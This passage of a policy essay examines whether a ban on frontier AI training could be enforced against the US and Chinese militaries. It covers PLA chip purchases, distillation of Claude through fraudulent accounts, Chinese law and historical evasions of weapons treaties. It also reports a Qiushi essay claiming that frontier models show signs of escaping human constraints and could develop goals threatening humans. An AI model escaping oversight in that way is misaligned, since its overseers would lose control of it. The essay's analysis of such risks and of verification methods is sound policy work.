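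Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA was seeking Nvidia and AMD chips, but they left the scale of these requests to a later study, and the requests don't prove that the PLA received any chips. Export controls aimed at the PLA are hard to enforce because it has so many suppliers. The vast majority of the private companies and research institutions in the 2025 study were not under American sanctions, so a company could buy a chip for civilian work and then use it on a military contract. McFaul said in CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* that the range of technologies the PLA was buying showed that America has limited ability to constrain it.

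Chinese developers can partly make up for scarce chips through distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. The developer needs an account with access to the stronger model, or many accounts, but not the model's weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation saves a developer much of the work of finding out how to get good answers, but it works best for catching up, because there is much less to copy once the developer's model is as good as the one it imitates.

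### If only the United States stopped

Chinese companies would almost certainly continue developing frontier AI under a ban that applied only to the United States. Zhipu's leaders have said they want its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

It is harder to say how much they would slow down. Chinese models still trail the best American ones, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University. Its deputy director, Cai Cuihong, describes China's effort so far as organised around catching up with American closed models. If that is right, an American ban would remove the target China has been working towards.

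The gap between Chinese and American models is small. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had been about seven months behind on average since 2023. If Chinese companies kept up their previous pace, they would reach the frozen American level in about seven months. At half that pace it would take 14 months, and at a quarter, 28. If the ban left today's American models on sale, Chinese companies could keep distilling them during this period, so the faster paces seem more likely. The main slowdown would come afterwards, when Chinese companies had to find out for themselves which expensive experiments were worth running.

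An American ban could also help China get chips. American companies would no longer need new ones for frontier training, and Nvidia would have a strong reason to lobby for more sales to China. Smugglers would find surplus chips easier to buy. Unless Congress tightened export controls at the same time, the extra chips might well make up for the lost American research.

An American ban would affect the PLA very little at first, since most of what it buys doesn't depend on next year's frontier model. Even for cyber operations, it would keep getting better models from Chinese companies, so its capabilities could improve without any military AI development. That is a better reason to worry about the ban than a secret PLA training run. The danger for the United States is that after a year or two the best models available to any armed force could be Chinese.

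An American halt might also reduce the pressure on the Chinese government to race. But as in the two-state game, a government that expects to win safely would take the lead.

### Who commands the PLA

The PLA belongs to the Communist Party rather than to the Chinese state. Its highest authority is the Party's Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. A state commission with the same name normally has the same members. The State Council, China's cabinet, runs the civilian ministries but does not command the army, and the defence minister has no direct command of troops.

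This leaves civilian regulators with almost no power over military AI. The Cyberspace Administration, which leads on AI rules, can order a company to withdraw a chatbot, but it can't inspect a PLA laboratory unless the army's leaders agree. The national legislature approves a defence budget that gives few details, and it doesn't hold hostile hearings as American committees do. Chinese law bars ordinary courts from hearing lawsuits over state acts of national defence, and the PLA has its own courts and prosecutors. Journalists work under Party supervision and broad secrecy laws.

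Secrecy also weakens the American checks, but they still produce results. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, sued in two courts and won in one. A Chinese company that disagreed with the PLA could not realistically do the same.

The important checks on China's military are inside the Communist Party. The Central Military Commission has its own discipline inspectors and auditors, and Xi can remove anyone. By January 2026, five of the six generals who had joined him on the commission in 2022 had come under investigation or lost their posts. An officer who ran a banned project against Xi's wishes would be taking an enormous risk.

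But the same purges show how much the army can hide. In July 2023 the PLA's equipment department asked the public for tips about procurement corruption dating back to October 2017. If investigators needed the public's help to find bribery from almost six years earlier, they might also miss a training run labeled as routine research. A large run would be harder to hide than a bribe, because it needs tens of thousands of scarce chips.

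The PLA has obeyed costly orders before, though slowly. In 1998 Jiang Zemin told it to give up its business empire, which included hotels and trading companies. It handed over thousands of firms but kept some commercial activities, and in 2016 the Central Military Commission ordered it to end its remaining paid services.

### What Chinese AI rules cover

China has no national AI law. Its best-known AI rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven civilian agencies, including the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security, issued in 2023. Article 2 covers services offered to the public in mainland China and excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A company could therefore train a frontier model for the PLA without coming under the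 measures. The EU's AI Act similarly excludes development before a product reaches the market.

A newer rule, which applies earlier in development, requires companies, universities and other organisations that create AI to have an ethics committee review their work, or to pay an outside one to do it. The review has to confirm that the technology doesn't endanger lives or undermine the Party-led social order. CSET translated a draft of the rule, the *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* from China's industry ministry (MIIT), and reports that the government released a final trial version in April 2026. According to Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET*, the draft covers scientific activities that could put health, dignity or public order at risk. That scope could include a university's work for the PLA, but a committee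 the university appointed itself is unlikely to block a military contract.

On 3 November 2026, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, promised to speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law and to set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). A 2017 plan had already aimed for a preliminary framework of AI laws by 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *China’s AI Law Recent Developments*.

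Chinese legal scholars have drafted one version of such a law. The *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* would cover developing AI as well as providing and using it. In CSET's translation, foundation models above a certain level of compute, size and use would count as "critical AI", and their developers would have to assess the risks at least once a year. Regulators could inspect sites and, with approval, seize equipment used illegally. But Article 59 makes departments of the State Council responsible for supervision, and the State Council does not command the PLA.

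China's Cybersecurity Law of 2016 leaves the protection of military networks to rules made by the Central Military Commission, and its Data Security Law of 2021 does the same for military data. A Chinese ban on frontier AI would probably contain a similar clause leaving military AI to the commission. That clause would not automatically let the PLA continue developing frontier AI, since the commission could issue its own ban, but foreigners might never see the text.

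### The evidence for restraint

In November 2026 the Party's main theory journal, *Qiushi*, published its starkest warning about AI so far. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance") (Qing Yuan, 2026) says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* ("What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face") (2026), so it was unlikely to be one writer's mistake.

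According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says the essay contains the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Other readers think the essay may express only the journal's own view. Some also read the Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

The recommendations are much milder than the warning. Qing Yuan wants AI to stay under human control at all times, but also wants room for industry to experiment, and doesn't propose a pause. Qing Yuan says that autonomous weapons and faster command systems could make a conflict escalate quickly, and calls for long-term dialogue about them. The essay blames "individual countries" that use export controls for the mistrust that has held up cooperation on military AI, and suggests that governments start with less sensitive subjects,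 such as weather warnings and disaster relief. A government preparing to limit its own army would probably give military AI a higher priority.

Senior officials have made similar statements for years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation behind Yudkowsky and Soares's campaign for a worldwide ban, collected many of them in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In 2023 China's ambassador to the UN said people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in 2025 against "reckless competition among countries", and in July 2026 Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control". MIRI chose these quotations because they support cooperation, so they don't show how often Chinese leaders say the opposite.

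Xi also compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, according to *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026) from Xinhua, the state news agency. Xinhua explains that development requires speed and that a horse without reins could run wild. This is an argument for better control of AI, and it gives little support to the idea that Beijing wants to stop developing it.

Some of the concern has reached official policy. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that China's AI safety framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, and The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers have been preparing for such risks. On military AI, China Justice Observer's *China to Regulate Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a position paper that the foreign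 ministry published in December 2021, with proposals on law, ethics, research and risk management. After that paper came out, the PLA published the thousands of AI requests and awards that CSET studied. The paper didn't stop the PLA from buying AI, but that doesn't make it insincere, since a country can regulate military AI and still buy a lot of it.

The Party's interest in survival may be a better reason to expect restraint than any of these statements. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* traces China's approach to AI partly to an authoritarian state's need to stay in control of a huge and changing society. A system that nobody can control would threaten the Party as much as anyone else, and even one that worked perfectly could threaten Xi if a general controlled it. Both fears give the Party a reason to keep the PLA from running an independent project. But the fear of a disloyal general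 could also lead Xi to build one national project under his own supervision, with the army as a customer.

### If China adopted a ban

A Chinese ban would cut the PLA off from new models, just as an American ban would cut off the Pentagon, but the PLA could replace its suppliers more quickly. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and its mobilisation law lets the state requisition civilian property in an emergency. If Xi wanted the work to continue, he could move a company's researchers, chips and weights into a military project without worrying much about lawsuits or a budget vote. The project would be limited mainly by the supply of chips and by talented people's willingness to do good work under orders.

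Whether the PLA continued developing AI would therefore depend mostly on why Xi had agreed to the ban. If he feared losing control of AI, he would have good reason to apply the ban to the army too, because a military model could escape as easily as a civilian one. If he agreed mainly to get the United States to stop, and doubted that it would, a secret military project would be a natural hedge. The PLA's record makes a project that Xi approved much more plausible than one that officers hid from him.

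The evidence doesn't show whether restraint or ambition would be stronger. The signs of restraint are mostly speeches and essays, which are usually less reliable than the contracts that suggest ambition. But the contracts are for military use, and a government can be eager to buy targeting software and still be afraid of superintelligence. I am confident that the PLA would keep using the models it had, but much less confident that it would train new ones.

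Outsiders would have trouble finding out what the Chinese state and army were doing under a ban. Probasco and colleagues could not tell from the public requests they analysed which projects had produced working systems or what the PLA bought in secret, and those requests are no longer online. Foreign inspectors could learn more, but according to Chatham House, China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

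## How states have evaded and kept earlier bans

Armies and intelligence agencies have broken some earlier bans and obeyed others. The closest precedents for a Pentagon programme that breaks an American statute are cases where an agency evaded its own government, and the closest precedents for cheating on an international ban are cases where a state broke a treaty. Both involve covert programmes, so they have little bearing on an open exemption like the one in the Atomic Energy Act.

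### Agencies that evaded their own government

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and in February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, which are poisons made by living things. The CIA was supposed to give up its stocks, but in May 1975 its staff found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, in a little-used storeroom. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976), the record of a Senate investigation, describes how the toxin got there.

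The Army had been keeping the toxin for the CIA at Fort Detrick, its biological laboratory in Maryland. Nathan Gordon, who ran the CIA's chemistry branch, moved it to a CIA laboratory after talking to the officer in charge of the project. He explained that destroying the toxin made no sense because it had been so expensive and difficult to isolate. The two men told nobody else, not even their immediate superior. Richard Helms, then the CIA's director, remembered clear instructions to destroy the stockpile. Gordon told the Church Committee that nobody had ordered him to search out and destroy the toxin, and that his laboratory had accepted 5 grams, less than half of what turned up.

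The secret lasted five years, until a later director, William Colby, told staff to report any questionable past activity and an officer from outside the project mentioned Fort Detrick. Nobody went to prison, but the committee's wider findings led Congress to set up permanent intelligence committees. The episode is good evidence that a small, valuable item can survive a president's order, but it gives little reason to think an agency would defy one on a large scale, because the Army apparently destroyed the rest of the CIA's stockpile in 1970, as ordered.

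Total Information Awareness, the Pentagon data-mining project that Congress defunded in 2003, is a less clear case of evasion because Congress authorised part of what continued. The research programmes behind the project had a $137.5 million budget in fiscal 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*. The law, printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), cut off money for the project and "any successor program". It exempted certain tools, described in a classified annex, for analysing foreign intelligence on terrorism. Agencies could use these tools only in military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against non-US citizens.

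In National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006), the journalist Shane Harris reported that two of the project's most important parts had moved to a research group at the headquarters of the National Security Agency. The system that tied the project's tools together, which had a $19 million contract, became "Basketball". The other, Genoa II, became "Topsail", and in October 2005 a contractor won $3.7 million to work on it. An employee of one contractor reminded colleagues that the old project "has been terminated and should be referenced in that fashion".

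Harris learned this from documents and anonymous intelligence sources, more than two years after the ban. Senator Ron Wyden, who had helped lead the effort to close the project, could not find out at a public hearing that month whether parts of it had moved. The director of national intelligence and the head of the FBI said they didn't know, and a former head of the National Security Agency offered to answer in closed session. By then Topsail was losing its funding. The two contracts come to about $23 million, roughly a sixth of the 2003 budget, so the ban probably shrank the work a good deal.

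The Contra affair was a more deliberate evasion and involved more senior people. The 1984 ban on funding the Contras, the strictest version of the Boland Amendment, applied to the CIA, the Pentagon and any other "agency or entity" involved in intelligence. Oliver North and other National Security Council staff took over support for the Contras, and their defenders argued that the ban did not cover the council because it was not an intelligence agency. Saudi Arabia gave the Contras $32 million and Taiwan gave $2 million. At least $3.8 million more came from the secret arms sales to Iran.

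The operation ran for about two years. In October 1986 Nicaraguan soldiers shot down one of its supply planes and captured an American crew member, and a month later a Lebanese magazine revealed the Iranian sales. Prosecutors won convictions against 11 people, but appeals courts overturned two, and President George H. W. Bush pardoned six of the people involved. The case shows that White House officials will exploit a loophole, here the word "entity", when they care enough about the goal. But all the money involved would pay for only about 0.4 per cent of a $10 billion data centre.

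### States that broke treaties

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned Germany from making military aircraft, tanks, submarines or chemical weapons. Allied inspectors worked inside Germany to enforce this, so the army moved much of the forbidden work to the Soviet Union. *Sowing the Wind*, by the historian Ian Johnson in War on the Rocks, describes a flying school at Lipetsk, a tank school at Kazan and two sites for testing poison gas. Nearly 1,000 German pilots, observers, mechanics and engineers lived at Lipetsk at one time or another. All seven German aircraft manufacturers secretly sent prototypes there.

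At first the army hid the work from its own government as well as from the Allies, and paid for it partly out of secret funds. The owner of the aircraft company Junkers, who had lost a great deal of money on a factory near Moscow, leaked the story to members of the German parliament in December 1926. The *Manchester Guardian* published it and the government fell, but Lipetsk then expanded. In January 1927 the inspectors reported that Germany had never disarmed and had never intended to, and the Allies did almost nothing. In 1931 a German court sentenced the editor Carl von Ossietzky and the journalist Walter Kreiser to 18 months in prison for revealing that the army was secretly building an air force. The Soviet bases stayed open until 1933, when Hitler no longer saw a need to hide the work.

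The Allies found the programme but failed to stop it. Britain tended to sympathise with Germany, the United States was indifferent, and France could not act alone. Johnson, in *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration*, traces the problem to 1919, when the US Senate rejected the treaty and an American and British promise to protect France lapsed as a result. Britain and France then tried and failed for nearly two decades to form a peacetime alliance.

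Versailles did have some effect. Before 1933 Germany built prototypes and trained specialists, but it had no air force that could fight a war. The secret bases preserved know-how that let Germany rearm quickly once it stopped pretending to comply.

The Soviet biological weapons programme was much larger. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force from 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that Britain's draft included on-site checks and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both. At the end of 1971, just before signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its programme.

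The expanded programme had 40 to 50 facilities under the defence, agriculture and health ministries and a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight factories were ready to produce thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, put the total staff at about 70,000, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. About 40,000 of them worked for Biopreparat, including about 9,000 scientists and engineers.

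*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives two main reasons for the expansion. One is that the Soviet authorities distrusted Nixon's decision. Every former weapons scientist whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed had attended briefings where the KGB said the American programme was continuing. The other is that particular people wanted funding. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist, reportedly found that Soviet leaders would not pay for new medicines but would pay for a new weapon. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, needed to save it from colleagues who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless.

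The United States may have made the distrust worse. After Nixon's announcement, US agencies used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that the American biological programme was continuing in secret. Leitenberg concludes from interviews with former officials and scientists that the deception didn't affect the Soviet decision. But the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, says it may have reinforced what the Soviets already believed.

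The programme nearly came to light in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk. They killed at least 68 people, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accident at the plant, but the biologist Matthew Meselson doubted their evidence, mostly second-hand reports from Soviet doctors, according to the National Security Archive. The cause remained in dispute for more than a decade, until Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues showed in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

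The Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for 14 years when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the main institutes in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in October 1989. The programme turned out to be ten times larger than British and American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The programme did not end quickly after it was exposed. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when British and American officials pressed Soviet leaders to close it. President Gorbachev knew about the programme but repeatedly denied that it existed. President Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to end it, but did not remove the officials who had run it. Russia agreed to let foreigners visit its military laboratories, then dragged out the negotiations until they collapsed in 1996. In 2014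 the three main laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

### Bans that governments kept

The United States made biological weapons from 1943 until Nixon ended the programme. The Army destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972, with American and foreign reporters watching, and the National Cancer Institute took over laboratories at Fort Detrick. Zilinskas describes a visit in August 1972 by four Soviet officials, whose leader complained that the visit was superficial.

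The best evidence that the Army complied is that Soviet intelligence never found a secret American programme, though it had every reason to look for one. The CIA breached the same order with its toxin, but the breach was small. The convention allows defensive research, but there was a dispute about its limits. In 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb to learn how it worked, and some officials thought this went too far.

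Nixon gave up relatively little, because American officials thought biological weapons had limited military use and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. This also explains why the United States did not restart its own weapons programme after 1989, when it learned that the Soviet Union had been cheating on an enormous scale. Instead, it put pressure on Moscow and spent more on defences. Under the rule for deciding whether to cheat, the probability that the rival was cheating had risen to 1, but an American programme could still prevent only a small loss.

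Destroying American chemical weapons took longer and cost far more. Congress ordered the Army to get rid of most of its old stockpile in 1985, partly because it was decaying, and destruction began in 1990. When the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, the United States declared about 27,800 tonnes of chemical agent. It was supposed to destroy all of this by 2007, got an extension to 2012 and missed that deadline too. Workers in Kentucky destroyed the last declared weapon, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin, in July 2023. The programme had cost around $40 billion.

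The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the treaty, had inspectors at the plants, and the reasons for the delay were public. Residents near several depots opposed burning nerve agents, and in Kentucky and Colorado the government had to develop other methods. The Army had little reason to stall, because in 1991 President Bush had renounced the use of chemical weapons even in retaliation. An outsider who knew only about the missed deadlines might have suspected cheating.

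Inspectors can count the weapons a state declares much more easily than they can find the ones it hides. Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes in September 2017. Six months later, attackers used Novichok, a Russian-developed nerve agent, against the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, and Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. No comparable evidence exists against the United States, but the inspectors' records can't by themselves rule out a hidden stock.

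The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 covered weapons that both sides valued. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

Each side listed its missiles, and the other side's inspectors checked the lists, watched the missiles being destroyed and made short-notice visits for years afterwards. Inspectors also lived beside one missile factory in each country, at Votkinsk in the Soviet Union and Magna in Utah, and monitored what left. The rule was easy to apply because having even one banned missile after the deadline was a violation.

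Inspections ended in 2001, as scheduled in the treaty. American officials say that Russia began developing a forbidden cruise missile by the mid-2000s. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019, while Russia denied any breach. The timing suggests that inspections had helped but doesn't prove it, because relations between the two countries had also become much worse.

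### What differed

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre argue that arms control succeeds when states want the limit and the limit is workable. To decide whether they want a limit, states weigh the weapon's military value against how horrible it seems, including how much it would harm civilians or destabilise politics. A limit is workable if the rule is clear, governments can control their own forces well enough to obey it, states can check on one another, and only a few countries need to agree. The paper finds that a limit's legal status matters little, and that states comply mostly because they fear that rivals would respond in kind.

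The ban on poison gas before the First World War is a good example of an unclear rule. It covered only gas from projectiles, so Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915. A ban on training frontier AI that did not cover tuning would leave a similar loophole.

The table applies four of these considerations to the eight cases. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Case | Result | Time before exposure | Military value | Ease of inspection | People involved | Fear of a rival |
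|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA shellfish toxin | Two officers disobeyed | 5 years | Very low | Very hard | 2 | Low |
| Total Information Awareness | Parts continued, some with permission | Over 2 years | Uncertain | Hard | Several contractors' staff | High (terrorists) |
| Aid to the Contras | White House staff evaded the law | 2 years | Moderate | Moderate | Dozens | High |
| German rearmament | Broken | About 4 years | High | Moderate at home, hard abroad | Thousands | High |
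| Soviet biological weapons | Broken | 14 years | Doubtful | Hard, with no inspectors | About 70,000 | High |
| US biological weapons | Kept, with small exceptions | – | Low | Hard | Thousands | Moderate |
| US chemical stockpile | Kept, 11 years late | – | Low | Easy at declared sites | Thousands | Low |
| INF Treaty | Kept while inspections lasted | – | High | Easy | Thousands | High |

Lamberth and Scharre observe that arms control mostly succeeds for weapons that aren't especially valuable. The two American stockpiles fit this pattern well, but the Soviet biological programme does not. Leitenberg found that its weapons could not have reached the continental United States outside Alaska, and historians still don't know exactly what Moscow meant to use them for. The programme grew anyway, because Soviet officials believed the Americans were cheating and because the scientists and officers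 involved benefited from it. A country can therefore build a large covert programme around a weapon that is nearly useless to it.

The INF Treaty is the most informative comparison with that programme, because both involved the same Soviet leader and the same rival at the same time. Between 1988 and 1991, Gorbachev's government destroyed more than 1,800 missiles while American inspectors watched. In those same years it kept an illegal biological weapons programme and lied about it to the American president. The missiles were surely worth more to the Soviet army than the biological weapons. The obvious difference is that only the INF Treaty had inspectors.

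This comparison covers only two treaties, however, and they differed in other ways. Negotiators can agree on inspections more easily when the weapon is large and easy to count. Both countries also kept thousands of longer-range nuclear warheads that could hit many of the same targets, so they lost less than it might seem by giving up one class of missile.

The number of people involved in a secret is a poor guide to how long it lasts. Two men kept the toxin hidden for five years, while the Soviet programme stayed mostly hidden for 14 years with about 70,000 people involved. The Contra operation involved far fewer people than the Soviet programme but came out after two years. The Soviet secret lasted partly because few of the 70,000 could leave the country or speak to a free press, and many knew only their own part of the work.

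Fear of a rival was high in most of the cases where someone broke the rules, but it was also high in the INF case. Such fear seems to tempt states to cheat without determining whether they do. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states, which found that violations of the laws of war by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Morrow writes that "unilateral restraint is rare." The American decision not to restart its biological weapons programme is an exception, but that decision was easy to make.

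### What the record leaves out

Nobody can estimate from these eight cases how often governments cheat. Historians can only write about cheating that somebody discovered, so programmes that stayed secret are missing. Quiet compliance is missing too, because few people buy books about armies that obeyed orders.

These two gaps bias the historical record in opposite directions. Suppose governments keep 60 of 100 bans and break 40, and outsiders discover half of the breaches. The other 20 breaches stay hidden, so 80 cases look like compliance. If historians write about all 20 known breaches but only a quarter of those 80 cases, they record 20 of each. Breaches then make up half of the record rather than the true 40 per cent, and governments look worse than they are. If outsiders discovered only 4 of the 40 breaches, historians would record 24 cases of compliance. The recorded share of breaches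 would fall to 14 per cent, and governments would look better than they are. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good enough evidence to say which version is closer to the truth.

The Soviet case shows how much exposing a secret programme can depend on luck. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, judged Western intelligence on the programme in the 1970s to be "meager and often of dubious value". They learned more from interviews, including about a dozen with former Soviet weapons scientists, than from declassified records. If Pasechnik had not defected and the Soviet Union had survived, the programme might have remained a disputed rumour.

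Three of the five evasions are American, partly because the American press prints leaks and the Senate publishes testimony. None is Chinese, but this is a gap in the evidence and does not show that China complied with earlier bans. The cases are therefore a better guide to what the Pentagon might do than to what the PLA might do.

The evasions that came to light may also have been unusually badly hidden. Exposure was helped by a grudge held by Junkers' owner and by a crewman who survived a plane crash. A programme without such bad luck could last longer than any in the table, or could be running now.

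### How well the cases fit AI

A covert frontier programme would be far larger than any of the three American evasions. Its 130,000 chips would be too many to keep in a storeroom and too expensive to buy with a gift from a foreign king. In money and equipment, it would be closer to the Soviet biological complex or a missile force. It would need far fewer people than the Soviet complex, so there would be fewer potential defectors, but it would have more hardware to find.

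The toxin case is a much better precedent for model weights. If a ban ordered agencies to delete models they already had, some mid-level official would probably decide, as Gordon did with the toxin, that a model was too expensive to remake, and keep a copy on a few hard drives. This risk matters for bans on possession, like the Sanders–Casar bill, but hardly at all for a ban that covers only new training runs.

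Total Information Awareness is the closest precedent for tuning an existing model under a ban. Its managers changed the names and the sponsor and continued working on similar software, often under the same contracts. An agency could relabel a modest amount of further training just as easily, and a senator who asked about it might be offered an answer in closed session, as happened with Total Information Awareness.

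A data centre is easier to see than a germ laboratory, but its purpose can be just as hard to determine. Outsiders could not tell whether a Biopreparat factory made vaccines or weapons, and a building full of chips looks much the same whether it trains a new model or runs an old one. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a state can also get around any rule about software by changing the software as soon as the inspectors leave. They are more optimistic about limits on compute, because a banned project needs so many chips that the limits could work even if some leaked through. No earlier treaty in the table had a physical bottleneck quite like this, so their record may be too pessimistic a guide to limits on compute.

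Germany moved banned work to the Soviet Union and shared the results with its host. An agency that could not train a model at home could similarly rent a data centre in a country that had not joined the treaty and share the results with that country.

Germany's aircraft and tank makers willingly helped the state evade the Versailles treaty, which had left them with skilled engineers and no legal market for military designs. A civilian ban would put AI companies in a similar position, so the Pentagon's need to involve them would not necessarily make evasion harder. The contractor behind Basketball was relieved when a new sponsor appeared. Companies can also expose a programme, as Junkers did after losing money on Germany's. Suppliers probably hinder evasion only if the law threatens them with serious penalties or many of their staff object.

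The reassuring precedents are weakest on military value, because the United States gave up biological and chemical weapons that it thought it could do without. If leaders believe that superintelligence would decide the next war, a ban on it would be more like a ban on nuclear weapons, which the nuclear powers have never accepted. If Scharre is right that armies gain more from learning to use AI than from having the best model, the comparison with chemical weapons is more reasonable. A ban that left existing models legal would also leave armies a partial substitute, much as the INF Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union keep their long-range missiles.

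Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states may find it easier to ban a weapon before their armed forces rely on it, and cite the bans on blinding lasers and on nuclear weapons in space. This is another reason for optimism, because although armies already use today's models, they can't yet depend on models that nobody has trained.

Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity and consider a complete ban on its military use unworkable. Some supporters of limits reply that biology is just as useful in civilian life, yet countries banned biological weapons without giving up medicine. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can restrict a dual-use technology, because the biotechnology industry grew enormously after the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and most countries have never had a known biological weapons programme.

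The Biological Weapons Convention bans activities based on their purpose. A state may keep dangerous microbes if the types and amounts make sense for peaceful or protective work, and Biopreparat used its civilian status as cover. A ban on frontier training could instead limit the amount of compute, so inspectors would not have to judge what a model was for. But that limit would stop civilian work along with military work. The convention required almost nothing of drug companies, whereas a frontier AI ban would stop some of the world's most valuable companies from developing their next main product.

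## How a hidden military AI programme could be detected and inspected

A secret frontier project would need tens of thousands of specialised chips, a building to put them in, as much electricity as a city, and people who know how to use it all. Governments can look for each of these in a different way.

| What the project needs | Where to look | Why it might not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales, shipping and customs records | Records miss smuggled chips |
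| Electricity | Utility data, and satellite images of power lines and substations | Some factories use as much |
| Cooling | Satellite images, including infrared | Small sites look ordinary |
| Construction | Satellite images, permits and suppliers' records | The purpose of a building may be unclear |
| Specialist staff | Interviews, employment records and whistleblowers | Each person may know only part of the project |
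| Communication between all these people | Intelligence agencies' intercepts and informants | Agencies can't share everything they find |

### Evidence from chips, suppliers and staff

Chips are the best place to start, because few companies can make them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need, and that only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Investigators could compare sales records with the chips each government declares. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also suggests using customs data to follow key components across borders. These methods would work less well against a Chinese project that bought from Huawei, whose records foreigners can't easily see.

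Existing records are incomplete enough that many AI chips could be hidden. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, but roughly a million would remain unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters of 100,000. Ownership records also don't show where the chips are, and the large data centres that Epoch AI has located hold only about 15 per cent of the total.

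Data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that their suppliers' documents could help reveal hidden sites. Building and running a data centre also takes electricians, cooling engineers and hardware technicians, most of whom would have no particular loyalty to the project.

When researchers stop publishing, it can be a sign that they have joined a secret programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, inferred that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. A government could similarly track what well-known AI researchers did after a ban, although many would change jobs for innocent reasons.

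Some of the staff might expose the programme, as a defector did with the Soviet biological weapons programme. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests paying whistleblowers, following the example of an American programme that gives people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A soldier or intelligence officer would risk much more than a banker, so Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

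### How much power a project would use

An H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. A cluster of 100,000 would therefore draw

100,000 × 1.4 kW = 140,000 kW = 140 megawatts

At 40 per cent of its peak speed, this cluster could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about five months.

In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) assumes more cooling, which would bring the power needed to about 160 megawatts. About 44,000 newer Blackwell chips could do the same work in the same time with about 90 megawatts.

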